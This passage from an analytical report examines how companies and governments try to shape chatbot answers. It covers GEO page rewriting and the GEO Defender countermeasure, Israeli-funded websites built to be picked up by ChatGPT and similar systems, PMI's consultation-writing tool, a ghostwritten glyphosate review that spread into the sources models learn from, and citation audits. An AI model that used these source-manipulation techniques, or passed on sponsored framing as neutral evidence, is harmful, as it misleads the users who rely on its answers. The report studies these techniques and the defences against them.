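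Filtering is difficult because optimised pages and good ones overlap. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, point out that checking facts will not catch a rewritten page that remains true to the original. Their defence, GEO Defender, combines a reranker trained to place original and other relevant pages above rewritten ones with written guidelines for the answering model on using sources. Another model compiled the guidelines by comparing successful and failed defences.

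They tested the defence on sets of ten pages, one of which they had rewritten with one of seven GEO methods. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, used the rewritten page in 50.32% of answers on average without the defence and 6.20% with it. With the defence, the models used ordinary pages 94.12% as much as they did when no page had been rewritten, and their answers were almost as good. A simple instruction to be wary of manipulated sources lowered the use of rewritten pages only to 46.98%. The full defence also worked on four GEO methods that were not used in its training.

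The 50% overstates the effect of rewriting, because the models would have used some of those pages anyway. The fall to 6% may mean that the defence penalises rewritten pages instead of only cancelling their advantage. If so, it would demote a health charity's page rewritten with GEO as readily as a casino group's. Like the quality filters for training data, the defence has no information about who paid for a page, so a lobbying report written without any GEO tool might pass as ordinary evidence.

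Defences that rely on text alone may also be inadequate when many accounts publish similar material. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the retrievable pages cited by nine AI search systems and linked between 4.5% and 20% of them to one paid network in China. They conclude that defences also need evidence about the accounts and platforms behind the pages.

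## Documented campaigns to shape chatbot answers

In most of those experiments, researchers wrote or rewrote the pages themselves. Companies and governments now pay for similar work, and some talk about it openly. The fullest records concern a government, because US law requires firms that promote a foreign government's views to the American public to register and file their contracts. That requirement does not apply when a domestic company hires a firm to influence what chatbots write about a proposed law.

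### Philip Morris and its website

Philip Morris International (PMI) sells Marlboro cigarettes and IQOS heated tobacco. Its global communications director, Moira Gilchrist, described the company's approach to chatbots in an August 2026 interview with Business Insider. According to the National Committee Against Smoking, a French anti-tobacco charity that summarised the interview in *Philip Morris International is accelerating its investment in artificial intelligence* (2026), Gilchrist called the company's website an important way to restore the facts because large language models get information there. PMI has shifted its effort from search engine optimisation (SEO) to generative engine optimisation (GEO), structuring its pages so that chatbots will pick them up. It also tests messages on simulated audience members before publishing them.

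The charity campaigns against PMI and was paraphrasing another outlet's interview, so the exact wording is uncertain. Its account gives no figures on whether chatbots use PMI's website more than before. A health agency could also say that it wants chatbots to find its facts, but it would choose to emphasise different ones. PMI's main message is its move to "smoke-free" products, which made up 43% of its net sales in early 2026. A chatbot could repeat that figure accurately without mentioning that most of PMI's sales still came from other products, chiefly cigarettes.

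The charity also discusses PMI's plan for a generative AI centre in Portugal with up to 100 specialists. The announced uses are industrial processes, data analysis and the company's own software, so the centre is weak evidence that PMI is trying to influence other companies' chatbots.

### AI-written replies to a tobacco consultation

PMI has also used AI to put text into the public record. The European Commission's consultation on revising its tobacco product and advertising directives drew 88,000 responses in a month, while similar consultations usually draw fewer than 1,000. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) reports that journalists at the Dutch public broadcasters KRO-NCRV and NOS analysed more than 65,000 of the responses. They concluded that AI had written 22,500 of these, or 35%, and that almost all of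 the AI-written responses came from a single tool built by PMI.

Posters in tobacconists' shops, emails to customers and adverts on the IQOS website directed people to the tool. It was called "Your Voice Your Choice" and mentioned Philip Morris only in small print. Users answered a few questions about what they smoked and what mattered to them, and the tool wrote a first-person response for them to submit. Only one of the eleven concerns they could select supported stricter rules. In at least 50 responses, the tool inserted objections to regulation that the user had not selected.

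Many of these people probably did oppose the new rules, even though they used software to phrase their opinions. The choice of concerns is more troubling, because it steered users towards the company's position before the tool wrote anything. Several Dutch health organisations filed complaints, and a large majority of the Dutch parliament condemned the campaign. The charity's later article refers to a Dutch finding that the campaign was illegal. Neither article includes a response from PMI.

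The company was trying to influence the Commission, and there is no sign that it was also targeting chatbots. But the Commission normally publishes consultation responses, and crawlers can collect them. A model's training data could then include thousands of differently worded versions of the same few arguments, most of which deduplication would not remove. The responses would also appear to come from ordinary citizens, so the data would not show the company's role. Nobody seems to have checked whether any of these responses are in a training dataset.

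### What public-affairs firms advise

Firms that help companies and campaigners influence legislation now sell generative engine optimization (GEO) among their services. *Own the AI Answer* (2025), a blog post by the public-affairs software supplier Quorum, describes a hypothetical legislative aide asking Perplexity how a bill would affect the local economy. The post says, "If your coalition's economic study is the cited source, you control the narrative."

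Quorum advises clients to publish pages that pose and answer the exact questions people ask, to list authors' credentials, and to stop blocking AI crawlers. It also recommends keeping Wikipedia pages on the organisation and its key legislation up to date, answering questions on Reddit, and placing opinion articles in major outlets. Much of this would help any organisation with something useful to publish. But when a trade body's argument appears in a Reddit thread instead of on its own website, it is separated from the page that identifies who is making it.

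The Herald Group, a public-affairs firm, makes a similar pitch. Hensel's *What AI Says About Your Organization Matters More Than You Think* describes an advocacy group that chatbots kept confusing with another organisation with the same acronym. The firm's solution included an FAQ page, changes to the website's settings, and schema markup, which is code that labels a page's contents for software. Correcting that confusion seems harmless, but Hensel also recommends using outside supporters and press coverage to change how chatbots frame an issue, which is closer to lobbying.

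In the firm's own audits, fewer than 25% of chatbot answers were favourable to the client, and in some cases 20% began with the opposing side's framing. These numbers are hard to interpret because Hensel does not give the questions, the number of answers or the definition of "favourable", and an answer that was not favourable may have been neutral. The firm also sells the remedy, so it has a reason to make the problem look serious. Still, the clients already had large content libraries and plenty of press coverage, so if the figures are roughly right, publishing a lot of material did not get their framing into most answers.

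Bowen Craggs' *How corporate digital teams are navigating a transformative moment* recommends that large companies' websites include pages setting out the company's position on every issue that matters to its business, so that both people and AI bots can refer to them. The consultancy points to Amazon, GSK and Nestlé as examples. These pages at least carry the company's name, so a chatbot that uses one can attribute the position to the company.

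Companies also try to influence pages they do not own. Axios' *Brands get the message* (2026) reports that Edie Kissko, HP's vice president of corporate affairs, told an industry event that outlets such as PC Mag now matter more for coverage of HP's products because AI bots scrape technology reviews. Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations teams, surveyed 1,115 communications professionals in May and June 2026. Axios' *Nobody owns GEO* reports that 55% were seeking coverage in authoritative publications to become more visible in AI answers.

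In the same survey, 73% of respondents called GEO at least somewhat important to their communications strategy. But 29% said nobody at their organisation was responsible for it, 24% said the communications team was, and 11% named the marketing leadership. The survey suggests that interest in GEO is common but often poorly organised, though the 73% includes respondents who consider it only somewhat important. Most of this work probably concerns brands and products, and the survey does not show how many respondents are trying to influence answers about regulation.

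### Clock Tower X and Israel

The best-documented campaign is the Israeli government's. Its main contractor is Clock Tower X, a US firm run by Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump. Havas, a French advertising group, acts as the intermediary through its German branch. Havas also sells advertisers a tool that ranks how they perform in chatbots' answers, according to Digiday's *Havas joins race to find answers to clients' zero-click search queries*.

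Clock Tower X registered in September 2025 under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires these disclosures. Sludge (2025) reported that the contract was worth $6 million through the end of that year. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, reported that at least 80% of the content had to suit young audiences and that the campaign had to achieve at least 50 million impressions a month. The contract also called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the type of model behind ChatGPT, so this clause is unusually direct evidence of intent to shape chatbot answers. The Washington Examiner reported in *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* that other clauses covered monthly SEO campaigns and placing messages with Salem Media Network, where Parscale is an executive.

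The press often values the contract at $46.5 million, but that total may count $6 million twice. In June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) filed new terms that set seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October, or $31.5 million in total. Adding the original $6 million and the $9 million from a December 2025 update gives $46.5 million. However, *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) and *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* (Poulson) describe that update as an increase from $6 million to $9 million, which would make the total $40.5 million. The larger figure of $145 million in Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* refers to the Israeli foreign ministry's whole global campaign.

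The filings do not separate the cost of the websites from the rest of the campaign, so none of these sums shows how much was spent on influencing chatbots. The June schedule labels every payment "Digital Advertising", and the stated purpose is a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, with no mention of AI. Parscale's team also runs adverts and a text-message campaign. The Intercept (2026) found that AI-written text conversations often sent people to the same websites that were meant to influence ChatGPT and Claude.

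Clock Tower X has created at least 11 websites, each with its own subject. Allyvia promotes the US–Israel alliance, Justorium covers law, Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker, and Truth About Iran criticises Iran. Shaw reports that within days of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, the network was publishing articles claiming that Iranians had celebrated the strikes. Most of the sites average only a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*.

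All the sites carry a footer notice that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of the State of Israel. The same notice appears on the version of Clock Tower X's *Promised Reform, Old Practice* (2026) filed with the Justice Department. The article, which is about the Palestinian Authority's payments to prisoners, begins with a short list of its main points, a format that GEO guides often recommend.

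Parscale told the Washington Examiner that the filings had already disclosed everything the newspaper claimed to have uncovered. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said he was correcting false claims, which he considers ethical because AI systems now shape public understanding. His team explained the method in Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*. Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built an imitation AI platform to test which content it would retrieve, and found that it favoured well-sourced, factual and tightly organised text.

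Those features broadly match the findings of GEO experiments, although a page that works well on an imitation platform may not work well on a real one. Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, said that nobody can persuade an AI system directly and described the work as "making sure your facts are eligible to be part of it". That is a more modest aim than the "framing results" in the contract.

### The Hanover Institute

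A second Israeli-funded project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, appeared in August 2026. It is a website that looks like a think tank's and is run by Piro, a US advertising agency working for Israel's government through Havas. The site published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words in nine days, according to a count by The Guardian cited in Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*. The reports have no named authors, and their titles are questions someone might ask a chatbot.

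The Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens with "No court has entered a verdict" and then reports zero trials and zero convictions. These statements can be accurate and still steer the reader, because they make the lack of a verdict the main point and leave the arrest warrants and other findings for later. A company could do the same by opening a page about a disputed product with the statement that no court has ruled against it.

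The reports do not always support the Israeli government's position. *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (Responsible Statecraft, 2026) notes that one report calls the evidence that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents "weak and full of exceptions", although Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted that theory. Occasional disagreement with the government could make a site look more credible.

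Piro's contract does not mention chatbots, so the evidence of intent is indirect. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* notes that the site has an llms.txt file, which makes its content easier for language models to read. Piro also advertises a service called "AI Story Optimization". Its filings include two Havas invoices, one for $100,000 and one for $900,000 that covered work ranging from audience research to scriptwriting. This explains why news reports give different prices for the campaign.

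Daniel Rosenberg, Piro's co-founder, told Politico that Israel had hired the agency to publish accurate, sourced facts and counter misinformation. The site names Piro in a notice at the foot of each page. Its "about" page defends the anonymous authorship by saying that readers should judge a finding by its sources and that the subject attracts harassment. Judging a finding by its sources leaves out how the evidence was selected, which readers can assess better if they know who selected it.

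### Whether chatbots cited the sites

Several news organisations tested whether the sites were reaching chatbots by asking the chatbots questions. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* describes Politico's test of the Hanover site. Midlane's (2026) *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* reports separate tests by Novara Media and the Jerusalem Post.

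| Test | Websites | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | Clock Tower X | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | No citations |
| Axios | Clock Tower X | ChatGPT | No citations |
| Drop Site News | Clock Tower X | Perplexity, Copilot | Both cited the sites |
| Politico, reported by Politis | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Both cited the site |
| Novara Media, reported by Midlane | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity | No citations |
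| Jerusalem Post, reported by Midlane | Hanover Institute | Perplexity | Relied heavily on the site |

Most of these were spot checks on different days with different questions, so the conflicting results are unsurprising. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude's search results can vary from one moment to the next, and that it reviews cases where low-quality sources reach users. The wording of a question can also matter. The Jerusalem Post asked whether the Israeli military is the most moral army, and the Hanover Institute had published a report with almost exactly that title. A site with more than 100 headlines phrased as questions has many chances to match a user's wording, even if it rarely appears in answers to other questions.

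The Hanover citations almost certainly came from retrieval. The site began publishing on 6 August 2026, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* (2026) dates the reported chatbot citations to 14 August, so a developer had almost no time to train a model on the new pages and release it. Politis also notes that Politico's test does not prove that the models trained on the material.

There is weaker evidence that chatbots were trained on the campaign's sites. Drop Site News said in its headline that Parscale's campaign was working. The article's opening, which the Quincy Institute (2026) republished, attributes that judgement to disinformation experts who reviewed the outlet's analysis of chatbot queries and training data. Responsible Statecraft, which the Quincy Institute publishes, reported that Copilot and Gemini had been "successfully trained" on the sites. But Microsoft and Google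 do not disclose everything their models train on, and a chatbot with web search can describe a site that was never in its training data. Drop Site News also cited the 250-document backdoor experiment, but that experiment does not show what it would take to change what a model says about a subject as widely discussed as Israel.

Drop Site News also tested whether chatbots would disclose the sponsor by asking them for the latest news from Paxpoint, one of Clock Tower X's sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the link to Israel, but Perplexity and Copilot did not. The sites' legal notices are in their footers, which software that extracts the main text of a page may discard. That would explain the omission, though nobody has tested it. A trade association's website may not have such a notice at all.

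When Drop Site News asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, the chatbot replied only "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. This does not show that Allyvia changed the answer, because many other pages argue for military cooperation and asking about benefits may encourage a yes. A better test would be to ask the same question many times with Allyvia available and many times with it blocked, then compare the answers.

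Public opinion data can't replace that comparison. Under its contract, Clock Tower X is judged partly on "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches, and Axios cites a Pew survey in which the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of Israel rose from 53% to 60% in a year. Two wars probably influenced opinion far more than any website, so the campaign may still have had some effect. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were incorporating information from its sites, but declined to release any data. The public record contains clear evidence of intent and spending, and a handful of citations, but almost no measurement of whether chatbots' answers changed.

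## Industry-written science as a source for models

The websites that Israel's contractors set up were new, and most had few visitors. A company's text can gain far more authority by appearing in a scientific journal under the names of outside academics. In ghostwriting, the people who write a paper leave their names off it and others sign it as authors. One apparently ghostwritten review of the weedkiller glyphosate spread through journals, government documents and Wikipedia, all of which language models learn from.

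Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published the review in Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology in 2000. They concluded that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate product, "does not pose a health risk to humans" under present and expected conditions of use.

### The emails

In 2017, a lawsuit over glyphosate and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, made Monsanto's internal emails public. In one, an employee planning a new paper with outside scientists suggested a way to keep costs down: "us doing the writing and they would just edit & sign their names" (Retraction Watch, *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way. In another email, a Monsanto scientist asked whether the people who worked on the review could have Roundup polo shirts as a thank-you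 (AFP, *Ghostwriters, polo shirts, and the fall of a landmark pesticide study*, 2025).

The review disclosed some of Monsanto's involvement. Its acknowledgements thanked company scientists for "significant contributions" and named several who had provided scientific support. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, considers this disclosure appropriate and denies that Monsanto's role amounted to authorship. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, investigated and found no evidence that he had broken its policy against ghostwritten papers.

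The email about signing names is still strong evidence, because the employee was describing the company's own practice to a colleague and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But it dates from 2015, long after the review came out, and it doesn't show which passages Monsanto wrote or how much the named authors changed.

### Journals, official documents and Wikipedia

Alexander Kaurov, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, studied what happened to the review after publication. In their summary for Undark, *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*, they reported that the review is among the 0.1% most cited academic works on glyphosate and that the vast majority of papers citing it do not mention its questionable origins. Papers from before 2017 could hardly have mentioned the emails, so the omission matters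 more in later ones.

Public health bodies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also cited the review without a caveat after 2017. In Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, Kaurov points to a 2024 Health New Zealand guideline that uses the review to support a statement that glyphosate has low acute toxicity, a narrower claim than that it does not cause cancer. An earlier Canadian Forest Service publication did cite the review in answer to a question about cancer, and described such reviews as the work of "highly qualified professional toxicologists".

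Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury, told the Science Media Centre that the review must have influenced a 2016 assessment for New Zealand's environmental regulator, because the assessment cites it and reached a similar conclusion. The citation does not prove this, because the assessor could have reached the same conclusion from other studies.

Kaurov and Oreskes also examined the edit histories of Wikipedia's articles on Roundup and glyphosate-based herbicides. Several editors had tried to add that the review was ghostwritten, but higher-level editors repeatedly removed these notes. Editors who defended using the review pointed out that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it.

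That rule is sensible for an encyclopaedia whose editors cannot investigate every paper themselves, but it made Wikipedia's treatment of the review depend on a journal that took eight years to act on the emails. One comment on a discussion page described a man in southern France who quoted the Wikipedia article at a farmers' safety meeting as evidence that glyphosate does not cause cancer.

### The retraction and its critics

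In July 2025, Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review. Martin van den Berg, one of its two chief editors, told Retraction Watch that this was the first complaint to reach him directly. Critics had written to the publisher, Elsevier, as early as 2002 about conflicts of interest at the journal, including concerns about Monsanto.

The retraction appeared in late November 2025. Van den Berg objected that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the review without being credited as authors. He also criticised the authors for basing their conclusions about cancer on Monsanto's unpublished studies when other studies existed. The food policy scholar Marion Nestle (2026) lists further points from his notice, including possible undisclosed payments from Monsanto to the authors. Van den Berg took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

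In July 2026, 66 researchers called for the journal to reverse its decision. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error. They say Williams and his co-authors could not get access to the missing studies, which belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and disclosed this limitation. Later reviews that included those studies reached similar conclusions. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that its reviewers had understood Monsanto's role from the acknowledgements, and that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment.

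These are good reasons to think the retraction changes little about the science, since regulators also examine the underlying studies. They are a weaker defence of the authorship, because a paper can reach the right conclusion and still mislead readers about who wrote it. Christopher Borgert, who organised the editorial and has worked for Monsanto and Bayer, partly conceded this in Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026). He said that if the email describes what happened, the Monsanto scientists "probably should have been authors", though he would not call it ghostwriting.

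Borgert and colleagues question their critics' interests too. They note that the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study, and link the fund to litigation campaigns against industry. Van den Berg has said the journal will not reverse the retraction.

### Two more papers

The editorial cites a 2015 review led by the toxicologist Helmut Greim, one of the 66 signatories, as support for the retracted review. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis, which published Greim's review, is now investigating it and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. The email about signing names had mentioned all three scientists as possible authors.

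Kirkland says his paper "was not ghostwritten" and that he and Kier were solely responsible for its content. Christian Strupp, one of Greim's co-authors, stands by their review. Bayer calls the allegations "absurd" and points out that the Greim review named a Monsanto employee as an author. The 2000 review, by contrast, named the company's scientists only in the acknowledgements.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the 2013 paper but continued to rely on it, according to an agency memo that Mother Jones obtained. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026) summarises the story. If the memo is right, even a regulator that knew the paper's origin did not disclose it to the public, or to anyone who later trained a model on the agency's documents.

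### What an accurate answer about glyphosate would be

The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015. The EPA maintains that it is unlikely to cause cancer in people. They disagree partly because they ask different questions. IARC considers whether a substance can cause cancer at all and does not estimate the risk at the doses people usually encounter. Shaw considers glyphosate a likely human carcinogen but thinks the risk from residues in food is negligible and the risk to farm workers significantly greater.

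The EPA is still reassessing glyphosate after a US appeals court ordered it to reconsider an earlier finding. It took public comments until 23 November 2026, according to Organic Consumers Association's *Tell the EPA to Ban Glyphosate Now* (2026), a campaign page. That week, a US government health institute published three documents that supporters of tighter rules presented as new evidence. Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, argues that the documents contain no new data and that the existing data do not support much of a link to cancer.

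A chatbot that says glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer at normal exposures may therefore be reporting what most regulators have concluded, even though the answer matches Monsanto's position. There would be clearer evidence of industry influence if the chatbot cited the 2000 review as independent research or left out its retraction.

### Why this differs from advertising

Advertisements and company web pages usually identify the company, and quality filters remove many of them from training data. The same filters favour academic and encyclopaedic writing, and models tend to give more weight to institutional sources in a prompt. A ghostwritten paper is therefore more likely than an advertisement to stay in the training data and to influence a model when it appears in a prompt, and so is any official document or Wikipedia article that repeats its conclusion.

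Information about a company's involvement in a paper can be lost before a model processes the text. If a guideline cites "Williams et al." with no caveat, the model cannot learn from the guideline that Monsanto was involved. Even when the full paper is available, retrieval software may pass on only the abstract or a short passage, without the acknowledgements. Better attribution by the model would not help much, because it could name its source correctly and still omit the company.

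Developers could hardly respond by removing journals and Wikipedia, which are among their better sources. Wikipedia can also preserve information about a group's interests. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Powered Web Search Gives Climate Deniers and Conspiracy Theorists Free Rein*, a researcher describes asking Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 about EIKE, a German group that denies climate change. Copilot mostly repeated EIKE's description of itself when the question used the group's English name, but called it a lobby organisation that spreads misinformation when the question used the German name. EIKE had a Wikipedia page in German but not in English, which may explain the difference, although two questions are too few to be sure.

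A model may also have learned about the ghostwriting from news reports, which have covered it since 2017. The original company records are harder to reach because, as Akselrad and Proctor (2026) explain in *INDRA*, general-purpose chatbots cannot directly search the main archives of documents released through litigation. They built a research tool on Anthropic's Claude that answers from those archives and labels any claim that comes from the model's training instead.

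In a sample answer on whether glyphosate is harmful, the tool described IARC's classification but did not call the causal link settled. It identified one table as a plaintiff's trial exhibit and treated it as part of the plaintiffs' argument, not as a neutral comparison. It also noted that Monsanto had recorded the classification in a memo aimed at disputing it. A model can evidently track who made a claim when it has the documents and detailed instructions. But the developers chose this example, and an ordinary chatbot has neither the documents nor the instructions.

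### Whether models use funding disclosures

Readers have good reason to ask who funded a study. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research which found that studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times more likely than those with no industry funding to reach a favourable conclusion rather than an unfavourable one.

Many disclosures are incomplete, however. *Big Tobacco Tries to Buy Your Trust Online*, by the tobacco industry watchdog STOP, describes a 2023 study of 553 publications by ten authors who had received direct or indirect tobacco funding. Of the conflict-of-interest declarations, 33% were complete, 51% were incomplete and 16% were missing. The researchers selected authors with industry funding, so these figures do not describe tobacco research in general. But a model that relied on the declarations in these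 publications would have had incomplete information about conflicts of interest about two-thirds of the time.

Complete disclosures may not change how readers judge a study either. In a randomised trial, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated the credibility of research abstracts with or without a disclosure of industry funding. The average rating was 4.64 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The psychiatrists found positive results less credible (4.29) than negative ones (5.10).

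There seems to be no equivalent experiment on language models that adds a funding statement to a study and measures whether the model gives the study less weight. Models can at least find such statements when asked. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry* describes software that extracted disclosed relationships from 2,046 studies of benzene, cobalt and aspartame. A person then decided which organisations belonged to industry or received money from it. The tool was designed for this task, so its results do not show whether a chatbot would consider funding when someone asks only whether aspartame is safe. It also cannot find undisclosed relationships.

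*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o mini gave identical manuscripts lower scores when they were attributed to less prestigious institutions. If other models behave similarly, academic names on a company's paper could raise a model's assessment of it. The 2026 paper also cites studies in which ChatGPT's quality reports on retracted articles did not mention the retractions, and other models mostly failed to recognise well-known retracted papers from their titles and abstracts. Chatbots with web search might do better because they can look up a paper's current status.

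Kaurov and Oreskes warn that AI conversations about glyphosate rely heavily on Wikipedia and academic literature, but their study traced citations and Wikipedia edits, not chatbots' answers. A newsletter they produce with the legal scholar Jason MacLean has since introduced a check, listed in *Everybody's business is nobody's business, and nobody's business is my business*, of how consistently AI assistants answer questions about contested science. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of the 2000 review on a model, so the review's influence on chatbots' answers is an inference.

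Researchers could test part of that link by asking a model whether glyphosate is safe after giving it one of three versions of the review's abstract: the original, one with an added sentence about Monsanto's role, and one with the retraction notice. They could then compare how much weight the model gives the review in each case. Measuring the review's effect through training would be much harder because many other documents reach the same conclusion, some by citing the review and others from separate evidence.

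## Audits of which sources chatbots cite

When a chatbot searches the web, it usually links to some of the pages it found. Outsiders can collect those links without access to the model or its training data, and several companies and research groups have done so on a large scale. These citation audits can show that a chatbot retrieved an industry's page, but they are much less useful for estimating how often this happens, because hardly any auditors sort pages by who paid for them.

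### Citation shares by type of source

The largest audits come from companies that sell software to public relations staff. Muck Rack's *What is AI Reading?* (2025) classified more than a million links that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity cited in response to questions asked between July and December 2025. Just under 25% of the links led to journalism. Corporate sites and blogs not owned by the company in the question made up 24%, down from 37% in July. The share leading to press releases rose from 1.2% to about 6%.

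Muck Rack's headline finding is that 82% of the links were "earned media", a PR term for coverage that a company neither owns nor pays for. But the category includes the 24% of links that led to other companies' sites. Muck Rack also reports that 94% of the links were unpaid, which implies that about 12% were companies' pages about themselves and 6% were press releases or other paid material. Adding these to the 24% means that about 42% of the links led to text that companies had written or paid for. Muck Rack's customers try to win press coverage, so the 82% figure is more useful to its business.

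The report's summary puts the share of press releases at 1%. That figure covers only links to three distribution services (PR Newswire, Business Wire and GlobeNewswire), while the 6% figure covers press releases on any site. About five in six of the cited press releases therefore appeared elsewhere, such as on a newspaper's website or the company's own.

These shares also change quickly. The next edition, announced in Muck Rack's *Generative Pulse* (2026), covered more than 25 million links from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Earned media accounted for 84%, and paid and advertorial content for 0.3%. PR Daily's *Updated data gives new peek into what’s fueling AI search today* reports that press releases had fallen back to 1.1%. *What is AI actually reading* (McCormick, 2026) quotes Muck Rack's explanation that ChatGPT was citing fewer of them. The remaining press releases appeared almost entirely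 in answers about industry trends, which is probably the Muck Rack question type closest to questions about regulation.

Meltwater, another PR software company, reports very different figures. Its *AI Search Visibility Report* (2026), based on more than 8 million citations, puts earned media and news at 35% and "other" at 55%. The two companies asked different questions, but much of the gap must come from their definitions.

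Some of Muck Rack's results count against industry capture. Most citations in answers about energy came from official and government sources, and answers about government tended to cite official sites or major news outlets. However, the published sample questions are mostly consumer queries. For example, two are about casino resorts, but none is about how the law should treat gambling.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, used questions closer to public policy. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, most of which people had previously put to AI search tools. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 domains. The researchers sorted only the 25 most cited domains by type. Within that group, government sites received 33% of the citations, Wikipedia 15.2%, academic and scientific sites 14.6%, and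 social media 8.8%.

Those 25 domains accounted for only 23.8% of all citations. The chatbots cited most of the other domains just once, and a trade association's website would probably be among them. The large share of citations to government sites is also less reassuring than it looks, because almost half went to PubMed Central and PubMed, US government databases of research papers that the government did not necessarily fund or write.

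The study mainly looked for AI-generated pages, which made up about 16% of the cited pages the researchers could check. The domains with the most AI-generated pages included commercial sites such as Greenly, which sells carbon-accounting software, and the scrap dealer Okon Recycling. But a test for AI writing cannot identify all commercially motivated pages, since companies also employ people to write.

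### Where an industry's page would be counted

Neither Muck Rack nor Allaham and Diakopoulos set out to measure industry influence. Their definitions would probably sort industry text like this:

| Cited page | Muck Rack | Allaham and Diakopoulos |
|---|---|---|
| Press release reprinted on a newspaper's site | Press release | News, or unsorted |
| Sponsored article in a newspaper | Paid content in the 2026 edition | News, or unsorted |
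| Tobacco company's page, when the question names the company | Owned | Unsorted |
| The same page, when the question names no company | Earned | Unsorted |
| Trade association's report | Earned, as a corporate or non-profit source | Unsorted |
| Industry-funded paper on PubMed Central | Earned, as academic research | Government |

The fourth row matters most for regulation. Muck Rack calls a corporate page "owned" only if it belongs to a company or product in the question. If someone asks whether a tobacco sales ban will work and the chatbot cites a Philip Morris page, Muck Rack counts it as earned media.

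The first two rows depend on Muck Rack's software recognising press releases and sponsored articles, which is not always easy. Muck Rack announced its 2026 results in a press release, and a copy appears on the Folsom Local News domain. A press release about AI search from Ahrefs (2026), a marketing company, appears on another newspaper's domain, labelled as third-party content. Someone sorting by domain would count both as journalism.

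Site ownership is difficult to code, even in studies that set out to measure it. In *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed 167,551 citations from answers about 128 brands. An earlier version reported that 14.3% of citations in the main dataset led to brands' own sites. Żatuchin has withdrawn that interpretation because the list of brand aliases used to produce it is missing from the public data and the result has not been reproduced. A replacement method gives 17.6%, but it only identifies sites associated with a brand, which may include dealerships.

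A technical error had also hidden most of the company pages that Gemini cited. Gemini's links passed through a Google redirect address, so the software labelled just one of about 23,000 as a company website. Correcting the error raised the number to 1,477.

### Citing, repeating and endorsing

A citation shows that a chatbot linked to a page, but not what the answer did with it. Suppose someone asks whether the government should raise the tax on heated tobacco, and one of the retrieved pages comes from an invented trade body, the Fair Duty Council, which tobacco companies fund. The answer could read:

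> The Fair Duty Council has published a report on this proposal. A higher tax will drive smokers to the black market. The government should therefore leave the tax as it is.

The answer's opening sentence cites the Council, the middle one repeats its claim as fact, and the last one endorses its policy. The answer names the Council but does not disclose its interest, because it leaves out who funds the Council.

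Like most GEO studies, a citation audit counts a page even if the answer rebuts it, and misses claims repeated without a source. A model may also draw on text it learned in training without citing it. In Muck Rack's 2026 data, Claude cited sources in only 55% of its responses, compared with 96% for ChatGPT.

Żatuchin points out that a chatbot can choose an answer first and attach citations afterward. Muck Rack's evidence, that answers change when citations are enabled, does not establish its claim that citations shape what AI says. Enabling citations may also enable web search, and the comparison cannot show that any particular source changed the answer.

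### Partisan sites posing as local news

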